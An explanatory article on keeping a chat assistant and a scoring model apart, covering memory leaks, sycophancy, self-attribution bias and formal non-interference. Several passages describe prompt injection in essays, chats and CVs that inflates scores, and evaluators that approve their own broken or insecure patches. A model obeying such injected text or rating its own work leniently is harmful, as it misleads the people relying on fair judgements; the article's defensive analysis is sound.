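# Keeping scoring and chat in separate AI model instances: information-flow boundaries and where they leak

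## What is kept apart when scoring and chat run in separate model instances?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text. The same model can answer a person's questions, mark an exam or decide whether another program may delete a file. Some systems run one copy of a model to chat with a person and another to score, grade or approve something connected with that person. Developers may keep the two copies apart as a security boundary, so that the conversation cannot sway the judgement or so that the person cannot learn the criteria behind it.

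In a scholarship programme, for example, applicants submit an essay through a web form, and a chat assistant answers their questions about deadlines, eligibility and paperwork. A second copy of the model scores each essay from 0 to 100 using a confidential set of criteria, or rubric. One applicant asks the assistant for more time and mentions that an illness kept her in hospital for two months. Her essay is about something else, and the rubric doesn't mention health. The programme is happy for the illness to affect her deadline, but not her score.

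### Instances, contexts and weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what text it produces from the text it receives. A model instance is one running use of the model with its own context, which is all the text the instance receives when it produces its next output: the developer's instructions, the person's messages, the instance's earlier replies, and any documents the software adds. In the scholarship system, the assistant is the instance that exchanges messages with a person (in other systems, it carries out the person's task). The evaluator is the instance that scores, grades or approves, and it can also be called the scorer here because its output is a score. Both instances may run on the same weights. An ordinary conversation adds to the context but doesn't change the weights.

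In the interfaces that developers use, a chat model's apparent memory of a conversation is a transcript that ordinary software stores and resends. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the whole history with every request. That history can even include "assistant" replies that the software wrote and Claude never produced. OpenAI also describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", and states that it does not train its models on text from its interface without the developer's explicit consent. If the programme's software sends the scorer only the rubric and one essay, the sentence about the hospital is absent from the scorer's context, even if the assistant replied to it a second earlier on the same weights.

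This also makes the separation easy to undo by accident. OpenAI lets a developer store a conversation and attach it to later requests by its identifier, across sessions, devices and jobs. If a programmer reuses the applicant's conversation identifier when calling the scorer, perhaps to keep her records together, that one parameter adds the entire chat to the scorer's context.

Memory features in consumer products are designed to carry text from one chat to another. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that ChatGPT can use information from past chats in later ones, and that users can turn this off. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the usual mechanism, in which software extracts short statements about the user from earlier chats and places them before the next question in the prompt. They tested 18 models on 200 cases in which stored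 facts from one part of a person's life had no bearing on a question about another. The median failure rate was 53%. Because they had searched for cases likely to cause failures, this figure measures how susceptible the models are, not how often users meet the problem.

Some users have seen an assistant carry information from one task into another. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell chat assistants. One had set up a nutrition persona in an assistant, later asked the same assistant where to have dinner with a friend, and was told that a place did not fit the diet. Seven of the twelve still welcomed memory because it spared them from explaining their needs again. The paper also cites an analysis of 80 ChatGPT users in which the system had created 96% of the memory entries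 without a request, and 35% of the users had health information among theirs. Opening a new chat window would therefore not separate scoring from chat for a scholarship officer who did both in one such account with memory on.

### Two harms in opposite directions

A boundary between assistant and scorer can keep the conversation from influencing the score, and keep the rubric and the score from leaking into the conversation. In security terms, the first protects integrity and the second protects confidentiality.

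The illness is an example of the first harm. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave five small language models sets of three job candidates who had the same name, gender, race and qualifications and differed only in their answer to a question about disability. Across 16 occupations, all five models favoured the candidate who declared no disability, and one model's explanation assumed that this candidate had built a career without needing accommodations. The models also favoured this candidate over those who declined to answer, so a right to stay silent would not have solved the problem. These models are now old and small, and a forced choice between otherwise identical candidates magnifies a slight preference that might barely change a mark out of 100.

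Other information in a conversation can change the scores a model gives. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reports an experiment by the researcher Warr, in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored the same piece of student writing under different descriptions of the student. The scores shifted with race, social class and schooling, and also with the order of prompts within the conversation. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that interaction history affected the reliability of grades for graduate students' reports on research papers, and it recommends an independent session for each submission. The direction of the shift hardly matters for fairness, because a scorer that added five points out of something like sympathy for an ill applicant would wrong those who kept their illnesses private.

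Flattery in the chat can also influence the score. Models tend towards sycophancy, shifting their answers towards what the user seems to believe or want. An applicant who keeps telling the assistant that her essay is the best thing she has ever written gives it that kind of signal. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested three models on factual questions with and without a remembered user belief that pointed to a wrong answer, and all three were less accurate when the belief was present. The effect could well be stronger for essay marks, which are less clear-cut than facts, but the experiment did not measure that.

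Prompt injection is text supplied as data that a model obeys as an instruction. For example, an applicant might type into the chat that any system reading these words must award full marks. Cutting the chat off from the scorer stops that injection, but not one pasted into the essay, which the scorer has to read. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) includes a small test of injection in the essay text, using GPT-4.1 and 100 ninth-grade essays. The injected instruction raised every essay's score by between 2 and 16 points on a 27-point scale, with an average gain of 6.43. The grading prompt had no defence against injection, so a more careful system should do better.

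The second harm can begin when an applicant innocently asks what the judges look for. If the same instance answers applicants and holds the rubric, only an instruction keeps the rubric secret, and a persistent applicant may find wording that gets round it. She can then write to criteria that other applicants have to guess. Leaked scores do a different kind of damage, because an applicant can keep revising a draft and asking for its score until it rises. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), Challen and Zilles describe a chat-based exam they built for a university course. Its structure guards against leaks because the instance that interviews the student "cannot leak answers it does not have."

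### Three arrangements

Which flows a system should permit depends on its purpose. Three arrangements cover most cases.

| Arrangement | From conversation to evaluator | From evaluator to conversation | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Nothing | Nothing | Help desk for applicants |
| One-way | All or part of the conversation | Nothing | Examination by conversation |
| Guided | All or part of the conversation | Limited guidance or decisions | Approval of an agent's actions |

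The scholarship programme wants the isolated arrangement because its scorer needs the essay, which applicants submit through the web form, but not the questions they ask the help desk. The drawback is that the assistant cannot tell an applicant why her essay received 61 points.

In an oral exam, the conversation is the work being graded, so the graders need to see it, but their output can still be kept out of the conversation. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes an exam at New York University in which voice agents question the student and three models grade the finished transcript against a rubric. Because grading starts after the exam ends, no grade or grader's comment can reach the student during it. However, if the student mentions an illness while answering, the graders see that too, unless the software passes on only part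 of the transcript.

The guided arrangement suits cases where the judgement has to change what happens next. An agent, a model instance that carries out a task by running commands, can look for another way only if it is told that the evaluator has refused a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such an evaluator for the company's programming tool. The evaluator reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and sends any refusal back to the agent with a reason. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces this mode as the default for everyone on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans who has not chosen another.

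Examinations can also take the guided form. In the exam that Challen and Zilles built, a hidden evaluator holds the rubric and tells the interviewer after each answer whether to probe further or move on. A follow-up question can reveal to the student part of what the rubric covers. For example, a student who is asked who takes part in a Turing test learns that the participants matter. Under the rubric, a student who volunteers the point therefore meets the criterion in full, while one who needed the specific question meets it only in part.

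### Naming the forbidden flow

An engineer could truthfully describe every one of these systems as running "separate instances", along with a system whose two instances share a memory store or one that forwards each chat to the scorer in full. "Separate" has no security meaning until someone names the information flows that the system must prevent. Two requirements would be enough for the scholarship programme. Nothing an applicant writes to the assistant may affect her score, and nothing in the rubric or in any score may affect what the assistant writes. Non-interference is the formal version of such requirements. A one-way arrangement can satisfy the second requirement while breaking the first, and a guided arrangement breaks both to some degree.

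Taheri and colleagues use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which describes an information flow by the type of information, its subject, its sender, its recipient and the terms on which it moves. The applicant disclosed her illness to get an extension, so sharing it with the person who sets deadlines respects those terms, but passing the same words to the scorer breaks them. A programme that wants hardship to count can ask every applicant about it on the form and keep the chat out of the scoring.

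Organisations separated roles like these between people long before anyone did so between programs. In 1965 the management researchers Meyer, Kay and French argued for splitting a manager's coaching of employees from the appraisal that affects their pay. *Whither Performance Appraisal*, a later article, explains that employees find feedback meaningful when it comes from a counselor, and that a manager who also judges them cannot easily fill that role. The benefit is not certain. When Boswell and Boudreau, in *Separating the Multiple Uses of Performance Appraisal*, studied a split that moved evaluation to the supervisor's own superior, employees' attitudes did not change, and those under the split said they were less likely to use the developmental side in future. In 1989 Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* formalised a stricter separation for financial analysts whose firm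 advises competitors. The firm sorts its clients into classes of competitors, such as banks and oil companies. An analyst may open the files of any one company in a class, but may not then open the files of the others in that class. Permission thus depends on what the analyst has already read, much as an instance's fitness to score depends on what its context already holds. Brewer and Nash also noticed that information could still leak if one analyst read Oil Company A's file and copied a passage into Bank A's file, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B could read it. They therefore added a rule that an analyst who can read one company's undisguised information may not write to another company's file. In the scholarship system, a shared file of notes on each applicant could leak information in the same way as Bank A's file.

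## Does a shared conversation change how a model judges?

Researchers test whether a conversation changes a model's judgement by keeping the judged item identical and varying only the context in which the model judges it. Most of these experiments have a model judge its own work, because developers using programming tools often ask an agent that has just changed a program, in the same conversation, whether the change is safe. The results apply only partly to the scholarship scorer, because it didn't write the essays it marks.

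### Models that rate their own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of asking a model to rate its own work. In the fresh-context condition, the work arrived in a user's message with no conversation before it. In the previous-turn condition, the model produced the work in one reply and the user asked for a rating in the next message. In the same-turn condition, the model produced the work and rated it in a single reply.

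The experiments covered ten models and four datasets of coding and tool use. In one dataset, the models tried to fix real bugs in open-source software, then rated their own fixes for correctness. In another, comments planted in the program's files encouraged the models to write insecure code. The other two cover computer use, such as dealing with scam emails or forwarding confidential documents to outsiders.

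For the software faults, automated tests show which fixes (patches) work, so the ratings can be checked against the test results. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the ratings separate working patches from broken ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The score was 0.99 in a fresh context, but when the model had just written the patches in the same conversation, it fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. The conversation mainly raised the ratings of broken patches, which a reviewer is supposed to catch.

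In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction when it judged the patch as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 in the conversation where it had leaked them. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before answering did not consistently help.

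### Why position matters more than a statement of authorship

Khullar and colleagues showed models an insecure patch in a fresh context and told them that they had written it, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. This made little difference to the risk ratings. For a given model, the averages typically lay within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The ratings were well below these averages when the patch was in the model's own earlier reply, which suggests that the bias comes from the shared conversation more than from knowing who wrote the work.

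A chat model receives a conversation as one stream of text, in which markers show which parts came from the user and which from the model. The sentence "you wrote this" is a claim inside the user's part, and the patch beside it still carries the user's marker. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, isolated the effect of that marker. He placed the same mistake, in the simplest case a wrong answer to a sum, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, and let the model continue. His measure compares how often the model then reaches the right answer:

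blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 90% of errors in the user's message but only 30% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of two thirds, the relative drop in its recovery rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models that do not reason at length before answering, even though the models had the knowledge to correct these errors.

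Tsui traces the blind spot to training. In the usual collections of example conversations, the median reply contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might begin a correction, so models train on very few replies that correct themselves. When he retrained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that do include corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Just adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. If models have learned to continue their own text but check text from a user, that would also explain much of what Khullar and colleagues saw, though neither experiment establishes that the two effects share a cause.

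Tsui planted the errors, so the 64.5% figure does not measure how often models miss their own mistakes in normal use. Of the errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8% when the same errors came from a user. Models trained to reason at length had a small or sometimes negative blind spot. That is reassuring for newer systems, but only about spontaneous correction. Khullar and colleagues asked outright for a rating, and reasoning models still showed the bias in their ratings.

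### Why tests on stored examples look too good

Developers often test an evaluator's reliability by inserting finished patches into the conversation as if the model had written them, then comparing its ratings with the truth. When Khullar and colleagues ran this test with patches that the rating model had not written, both shared-conversation formats scored 0.99, as good as a fresh context. The same formats scored 0.89 and 0.92 on patches the model had just produced. A developer who relied on the stored patches would therefore expect the evaluator to tell good patches from bad ones almost perfectly, but it would do noticeably worse on live work. The developer might also set a pass mark from the stored ratings, and live patches would then pass too easily because their ratings are inflated.

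The bias was strongest where the same model had written and rated the work. Khullar and colleagues infer that a model somehow recognises its own output, and that placing text in the assistant's turn is often not enough to produce the bias. An exception was their scam-email dataset, where ratings shifted even though it contains only stored actions. Their tasks were short, so it is unclear what happens over the long sessions in which programming agents now work.

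One suggested remedy is to copy the transcript and the proposed action into a new context and request the rating there. The evaluator still has the conversation, but as material from a user rather than as its own past. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse the model's earlier processing of the conversation.

### Cross-Context Review and its correction

If a shared conversation makes a model lenient, the model should also find more errors in a fresh session. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported errors that match planted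 ones) and recall (the share of planted errors that were reported).

| Review | What the reviewer sees | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| Same session, once | The conversation that produced the work | 25.7 | 28.6 | 19.4 (excluded) | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with request | The work and the original request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
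| Same session, repeated | The conversation and a first review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

The first version of the paper drew a much stronger conclusion than this table supports. It tested only the first run, where the fresh session beat all three alternatives by a statistically significant margin, but it stated that the ranking held in every run. When Song went back to the records for later work, he found that the fresh session had come first only in run 1.

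Song excluded the third run of the single same-session review because he could not confirm that the model had produced its error descriptions. The software had transcribed the reviews into structured files without keeping the model's original output, and 92% of that run's error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. The run was by far the weakest of the three for that condition. Excluding it raised the condition's average from 24.5 to 27.1 and reduced the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review from about four points to 1.5.

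The fresh session beats all three alternatives at the usual 5% threshold only if the doubtful run is included. Without that run, it clearly beats only the repeated same-session review (p = 0.004). Its advantage over a fresh session that also sees the request falls just short of the threshold (p = 0.057), and its advantage over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Thirty pieces of work are too few to conclude that a fresh session and a single same-session review are equally good, but the experiment gives no firm reason to think that leaving the conversation improves a first review.

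Even the surviving comparison has a rival explanation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives the wording he specified for each review, and only the repeated review told the model to concentrate on parts it had not pointed out before. A model that followed this instruction would pass over its best findings and look for weaker ones, which could lower its precision in any context. Also, many of the fresh-session reviews were in English and most of the same-session reviews were in Korean, but the matching software compared them all with Korean descriptions of the errors.

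### Review by a different model

The same study reused the 30 pieces of work and the earlier reviews, and added three reviewers from other developers: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each reviewed the work in a fresh session, with and without the original request. That made ten conditions and 900 sessions. Song excluded the doubtful run and 14 failed calls. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, 32.3 with the request and 32.1 without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest of the new reviewers, 24.0 with the request. None of the three differed significantly from the original model in a fresh session, which scored 28.6.

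Combining reviews from two different models made more difference. In the first run, two fresh-session reviews by the original model together found 64 of the 150 planted errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (p = 0.006). This may be because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer for this work, rather than because a second point of view helps, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces where all the calls had succeeded, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance.

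The most telling evidence on the effect of a conversation is the overlap between two reviews, meaning the errors both found as a share of those either found. Two fresh-session reviews by the original model overlapped by 52.2% on average, compared with 59.9% for a fresh-session review and a same-session review. Leaving the conversation therefore had no visible effect on which errors the model found, and a new context does not fix mistakes that come from the model's weights. Overlap between the original model and the other developers' models was lower, at 36.5% to 46.1%, although differences in how many errors each model finds can also reduce overlap.

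These results seem hard to reconcile with the large shifts that Khullar and colleagues measured. The difference may come from what the model was asked to do. Song asked it to find errors and listed five things to check, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating or a decision to approve. A reviewer asked for errors has less room to be lenient than one asked for a score. If that is right, a shared conversation is a greater risk for an evaluator that awards scores than for one that lists faults.

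### Scoring someone else's work

Self-attribution bias does not directly apply to an applicant's essay. It could apply indirectly if the help-desk assistant had praised a draft, because a scorer in the same conversation would then be judging what looks like its own earlier opinion.

*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* reports the closest experiment on judging other people's work. Grok 4.1 Fast graded 50 students' reports either independently or one after another in a continuing conversation. The grades differed significantly between the two methods, regardless of the order of the reports. The ranking of students also changed more between independent and sequential grading than between repeated rounds of independent grading. Independent grading placed 41.7% of the reports that human graders had marked low in the bottom fifth, compared with 33.3% and 25% for sequential grading.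 Those percentages would fit a group of only twelve such reports, so the difference may be only one or two students. The conversation history also consisted of earlier gradings, which a help-desk chat does not contain.

Earlier judgements seem to influence models especially strongly. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. Each item came either alone or after 5 to 50 other questions with their answers. The history changed the majority verdict in 15.3% of cases, ranging from 6.4% for meals to 29.3% for code. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, and items on which a model already wavered shifted about twice as much as the others. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) added a single random low score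 from a supposed earlier attempt, and seven of eight models marked the same text lower. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a case in which even a sample answer meant to guide the scorer shifted the marks of unrelated answers.

Ordinary chat has a weaker effect than earlier judgements. Temkit replaced the judgements with fifty trivia questions and answers, such as the capital of France, and repeated the test on 21 pieces of code with two small models. GPT-4.1 Nano's answers shifted by 5 percentage points, which could be chance, and Llama 3.2 3B's by 18. A history of evenly balanced judgements had shifted their answers on the same items by 30 and 45 points. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports a similar test on models that decide whether requests are harmful. Completely irrelevant information barely changed most models' accuracy. Accuracy can stay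 the same while individual verdicts flip in both directions, which matters to the applicants concerned. Still, a scorer that had read only a question about the closing date would probably give much the same mark.

A model may judge someone differently if it knows they are ill or want sympathy. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The models judged each narrator's conduct first with the post presented as someone else's, then with the identical post sent as the user's own message. Depending on the model, 27.7% to 46.3% of the critical verdicts disappeared when the post came from the user. Shifts towards criticism were much rarer. Most models withheld even more criticism when told that the user had recently felt lonely or distressed.

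That result could come from the information itself or from the model addressing the user, and the difference matters for the scholarship programme. Li and colleagues varied the user's mood only where the model was replying to that user, so they did not test whether distress softens an assessment meant for somebody else. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) shows that the form of the exchange matters by itself. Models accepted the same counter-argument more often when a user raised it in a follow-up message than when they had to compare it side by side with their original answer. A scorer that replies to the applicant is therefore more likely to be swayed than one that returns a number to the programme's software, even if both have read about the hospital.

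Models also differ in how much a conversation affects them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chats from 38 students and tested how much this material made models flatter or agree with people who asked for personal advice. A short profile of the user, drawn from the chats, increased such agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Some models became more agreeable even after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, with a 15% increase in Llama 4 Scout. The study tested advice rather than scoring, but its results make it unsafe to assume that if one model resists the influence of irrelevant chat, another will too.

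None of these experiments scores an essay with and without its author's help-desk chat. A programme could test this on its own past essays by scoring each one several times with no chat, with a chat about deadlines, and with a chat that also mentions an illness or praises the essay, then comparing the marks. Essays near the cut-off are worth checking separately, because Temkit found the largest shifts where the model was unsure. Meanwhile, the programme has little reason to risk showing the scorer the chat, since the chat contains nothing needed to apply the rubric. The decision is harder for an evaluator that approves an agent's actions, because the conversation that might bias it may also contain evidence it needs.

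## What does non-interference require of a language-model system?

Computer scientists precisely defined non-interference in 1982 for machines that always respond the same way to the same commands. The definition needs some adjustment for a language model, which may give the same essay 61 points on one run and 64 on another.

### Deleting one user's commands

The definition comes from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They describe a computer as a machine that is always in some state. Users give it commands, each command may change the state, and the state determines what each user sees. To find out whether one group of users interferes with another, take any sequence of commands and delete those that came from the first group. Computer scientists call this deletion a purge. The first group does not interfere with the second if, for every sequence w and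 every user u in the second group:

what u sees after w = what u sees after purge(w)

On a military computer, the first group might be "high" users, who work with secret files, and the second might be "low" users, who have no clearance. A low user should see the same screen whether or not a high user is at work.

A "user" in this definition can also be a program or a channel, so the chat and the web form can count as two users even though the same applicant types into both. Suppose that three things happen:

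1. Through the chat, the applicant asks for more time and mentions the hospital.
2. Through the form, she submits her essay.
3. A committee member asks for the score.

Purging the chat leaves steps 2 and 3, and the committee member must still see the same score. The programme's other requirement is that the assistant must still give the same replies when the commands that load the rubric and record the scores are purged.

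Non-interference is much stricter than a rule against quoting the rubric. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands that create and change the file must not interfere with a certain user, the system must keep reporting to that user that the file does not exist. Similarly, an applicant who asks the assistant whether the committee has scored her essay must get the same answer before and after the committee scores it. A help desk might reasonably want to answer truthfully, and the programme would then have to make an exception.

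The definition covers only what the machine shows its users. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that people may learn things in other ways but do not address them. If an engineer's description of the assistant includes the text of its replies but not how long they take, a proof based on that description does not rule out leaks through delays.

### Secrecy rules and integrity rules

Two older sets of rules address the problem by restricting what a program may read and write. In the 1970s, David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote rules to keep military files secret, under which a program may not read data above its own secrecy level or write to data below it. Kenneth Biba reversed these rules to keep data trustworthy, so that a program may not read data below its own integrity level or write to data above it. *SPA* (2026) applies both ideas to language-model agents, to keep sensitive data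 from reaching unauthorised destinations and untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs.

Suppose that the scorer and the rubric have the high level on both scales, and the assistant and the chat have the low level.

| Rules in force | May the scorer read the chat? | May the assistant read the rubric? |
|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula only | Yes | No |
| Biba only | No | Yes |
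| Both | No | No |

Bell–LaPadula and Biba each permit a harmful flow that the other blocks. Bell–LaPadula lets the scorer read about the hospital, because moving information up to a more secret level reveals nothing to those below. Biba lets the assistant read the rubric, because a trustworthy document cannot corrupt it. The programme therefore needs both sets of rules. It could instead declare the chat secret from the scorer and block both flows with secrecy rules alone, but that would obscure the reason for keeping the chat from the scorer, which is that it should not influence the judgement even if everybody is allowed to know what it contains.

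Strict rules also block information flows the programme needs. The essay comes from the applicant, just as the chat does, so Biba would bar the scorer from reading it. The programme therefore has to endorse the essay, which means accepting untrusted data for a trusted purpose. The matching exception for secrets is declassification, which the programme needs because a letter telling an applicant that she missed the cut-off reveals a little about the rubric and her score. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026) point out in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* that even a password checker violates non-interference, because it reveals whether a guess is right.

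Rules about reading and writing do not guarantee non-interference by themselves. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, points out that Bell–LaPadula never defines what counts as observing or altering data, so a perverse system could swap the two and still comply. The model also leaves out the system's own internal tables, such as the record of who may read what, and information can leak through those. Rushby proved that the rules do give non-interference if the permissions stay fixed, an action's output and the changes it makes depend only on data that the program may read, and the program changes only data that it may write. An engineer who relies on file permissions to separate an assistant from a scorer is assuming that these conditions hold.

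### Scores that vary from run to run

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so two runs can differ even if nothing has leaked. The definition therefore has to compare probabilities. Let S be the score, e the essay and r the rubric, and let c and c′ be any two chats. The score is free of interference from the chat if, for every possible score s:

P(S = s | e, r, c) = P(S = s | e, r, c′)

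In words, replacing one chat with another while keeping the essay and the rubric must leave the chance of every score unchanged. For the reverse direction, let A be everything the assistant writes, d the help-desk documents it may use, and t all the recorded scores. For every possible text a, and for any two rubrics and sets of scores:

P(A = a | c, d, r, t) = P(A = a | c, d, r′, t′)

*HyperPCTL* (2018) states the same idea for programs in general, requiring that the probability of each pattern of public outputs be the same whatever the secret is. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) gives an example in which a secret affects only the odds of each output. Several parts of a program take turns in random order, and the secret determines how many turns each part needs. The part with the most turns tends to finish last and so tends to determine the public output. An observer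 can learn little from one run but can work out the secret from how often each output appears over many runs.

Non-interference requires more than equal average scores, because a chat can change an applicant's chance of an award without changing the average. Suppose an essay scores 60 or 62 with equal probability after a chat about deadlines, and always scores 61 after a chat that mentions an illness. The average is 61 in both cases, but if the cut-off is 62, the essay has an even chance of an award after the first chat and no chance after the second.

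A programme may not need exact equality. Ahmadian and Torfah measure interference as the largest difference that changing the hidden input can make to the probability of an output. A system passes if this difference stays below a chosen limit. If the only outputs are "award" and "no award", a limit of 0.01 means that no chat could change an applicant's chance of an award by more than one percentage point.

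### Why one log is not enough

Suppose the programme's log records that an applicant mentioned a hospital stay to the chatbot and that her essay scored 61. That entry can't show whether the chat affected the score, because that depends on what the same essay would have scored after a different chat. Computer scientists call non-interference a hyperproperty, a property of a set of runs rather than of any single run. More logs of ordinary use don't help much, since hardly any two applicants submit the same essay.

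However, an engineer can check a complete log of a request to see whether the scorer's context held only the rubric and the essay in that run. If it did, and if nothing outside the context can affect the score, then the chat didn't affect the score. The second condition is an assumption about the model and the system around it.

This is the main security advantage of a separate instance. No such argument is available when the chat and the essay share a context. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, consider non-interference too strong a goal there, because any piece of text may weakly affect everything the model writes after it. They estimate how strongly each part of a context affects the output. In their example, a model screens a job applicant whose CV contains a planted instruction to recommend him at a salary of $200,000. The planted text had an estimated influence of 82 bits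 on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the instructions containing the hiring criteria.

### When the chat improves the essay

Non-interference can also forbid something harmless. Suppose the assistant tells the applicant that the limit is 1,000 words rather than 500, and she adds a paragraph that raises her score. Goguen and Meseguer intended their definition to cover systems with human parts, so an engineer could include the applicant in the system. Without the chat, she would not get the advice, so her essay would be shorter and her score lower. By the original definition, the chat has therefore interfered with the score.

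The programme's real policy lets the chat influence the essay and the essay influence the score, but does not let the chat influence the score directly. Such a policy is intransitive, because allowing the two steps does not allow the direct route. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The body of each message must pass through the encryption unit, while the address bypasses it unencrypted because the network has to read it. The original definition of non-interference can forbid all flow from the sender to the network or allow all of it, but it cannot require the flow to use those two routes.

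Rushby's remedy, taken from earlier work by Haigh and Young, is to delete fewer actions. The purge keeps an action if later actions could have carried its effects to the observer by permitted steps. Suppose the applicant asks the chat about the word limit, submits her essay, and then mentions the hospital in the chat before the scorer marks the essay. The revised purge keeps her question because the essay came after it and could carry its effects to the scorer. It deletes her remark about the hospital, which came too late to affect the essay, and the score must be the same without it.

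The revised definition requires a permitted intermediary but still doesn't limit what the intermediary passes on. If submitting the form made the software attach the whole chat to the essay, the revised purge would keep all the earlier messages, and this would not count as a violation. Rushby treats how intermediaries should behave as a separate problem. For the scholarship, the probability equation solves that problem by holding the essay's text fixed. The advice about the word limit may affect the score only through that text, so if two chats lead to different scores for the same text, information has taken some other route.

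### A language with a proof

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a form of non-interference for the whole of LLMbda, a small language for writing programs that converse with a model and run code the model writes. LLMbda treats a conversation as a list of messages and has two commands for isolating one piece of work from another. "Fork" saves the current conversation, does some work in a copy, then restores the original and keeps only the result. "Clear" empties the conversation.

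In one LLMbda example, a program gives a model instructions for finding postcodes, then forks the conversation once for each of three addresses. Each fork inherits the instructions but contains only its own address. Forking alone would not keep a chat from influencing a scorer, because the fork starts with a copy of the chat. An LLMbda program for scoring scholarship essays would fork the conversation, clear the copy, send it the rubric and the essay, and return the score. The original chat would then resume without the rubric in it.

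Every value in LLMbda also carries a label, which in the simplest examples can mark it as untrusted, secret, both or neither. A conversation acquires the labels of all the messages sent to it, and the model's replies inherit them. Clearing a conversation removes its label along with its text. The score would be labelled secret because of the rubric and untrusted because of the essay. If the program later sent the score to the assistant, the assistant's replies would also become secret, and a check before the applicant sees them could stop the program. The language also covers the case where a secret determines whether the program takes some action at all.

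The central theorem is termination-insensitive probabilistic non-interference. "Termination-insensitive" means that it tolerates one kind of leak, in which hidden data affects whether a program finishes. If the inputs to two runs differ only in data that an observer is not entitled to see, the theorem guarantees that the probabilities of what the observer sees are compatible, meaning they could become equal if the unfinished runs finished. The scores below are invented to show the difference.

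| | Score of 60 | Score of 70 | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chat | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Second chat, compatible with the first | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Second chat, incompatible with the first | 70% | 30% | 0% |

The second row would match the first if all its unfinished runs ended in a score of 70. The third row has no unfinished runs that could account for its difference from the first, so the theorem rules that row out.

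Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on the leak, which they measure as the statistical distance between the two runs, or half the sum of the differences between their outcome probabilities. This distance cannot exceed the average of the two runs' chances of not finishing. In the first two rows, the distance is half of 20%, or 10%, and the average chance of not finishing is also 10%, so this example leaks as much as the theorem allows. If every run finishes, the limit is zero, so the outcome probabilities are exactly equal, as required of the scorer. A run stopped by a label check counts as unfinished, so software that keeps retrying stopped runs can leak more than a single run would.

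The theorem holds for every program in the language, including code that the model writes while the program is running, provided that the programmer labels each source of data correctly and puts checks wherever data could do harm. It also assumes that each reply depends only on the conversation sent to the model, so it does not cover a provider whose service remembers earlier requests.

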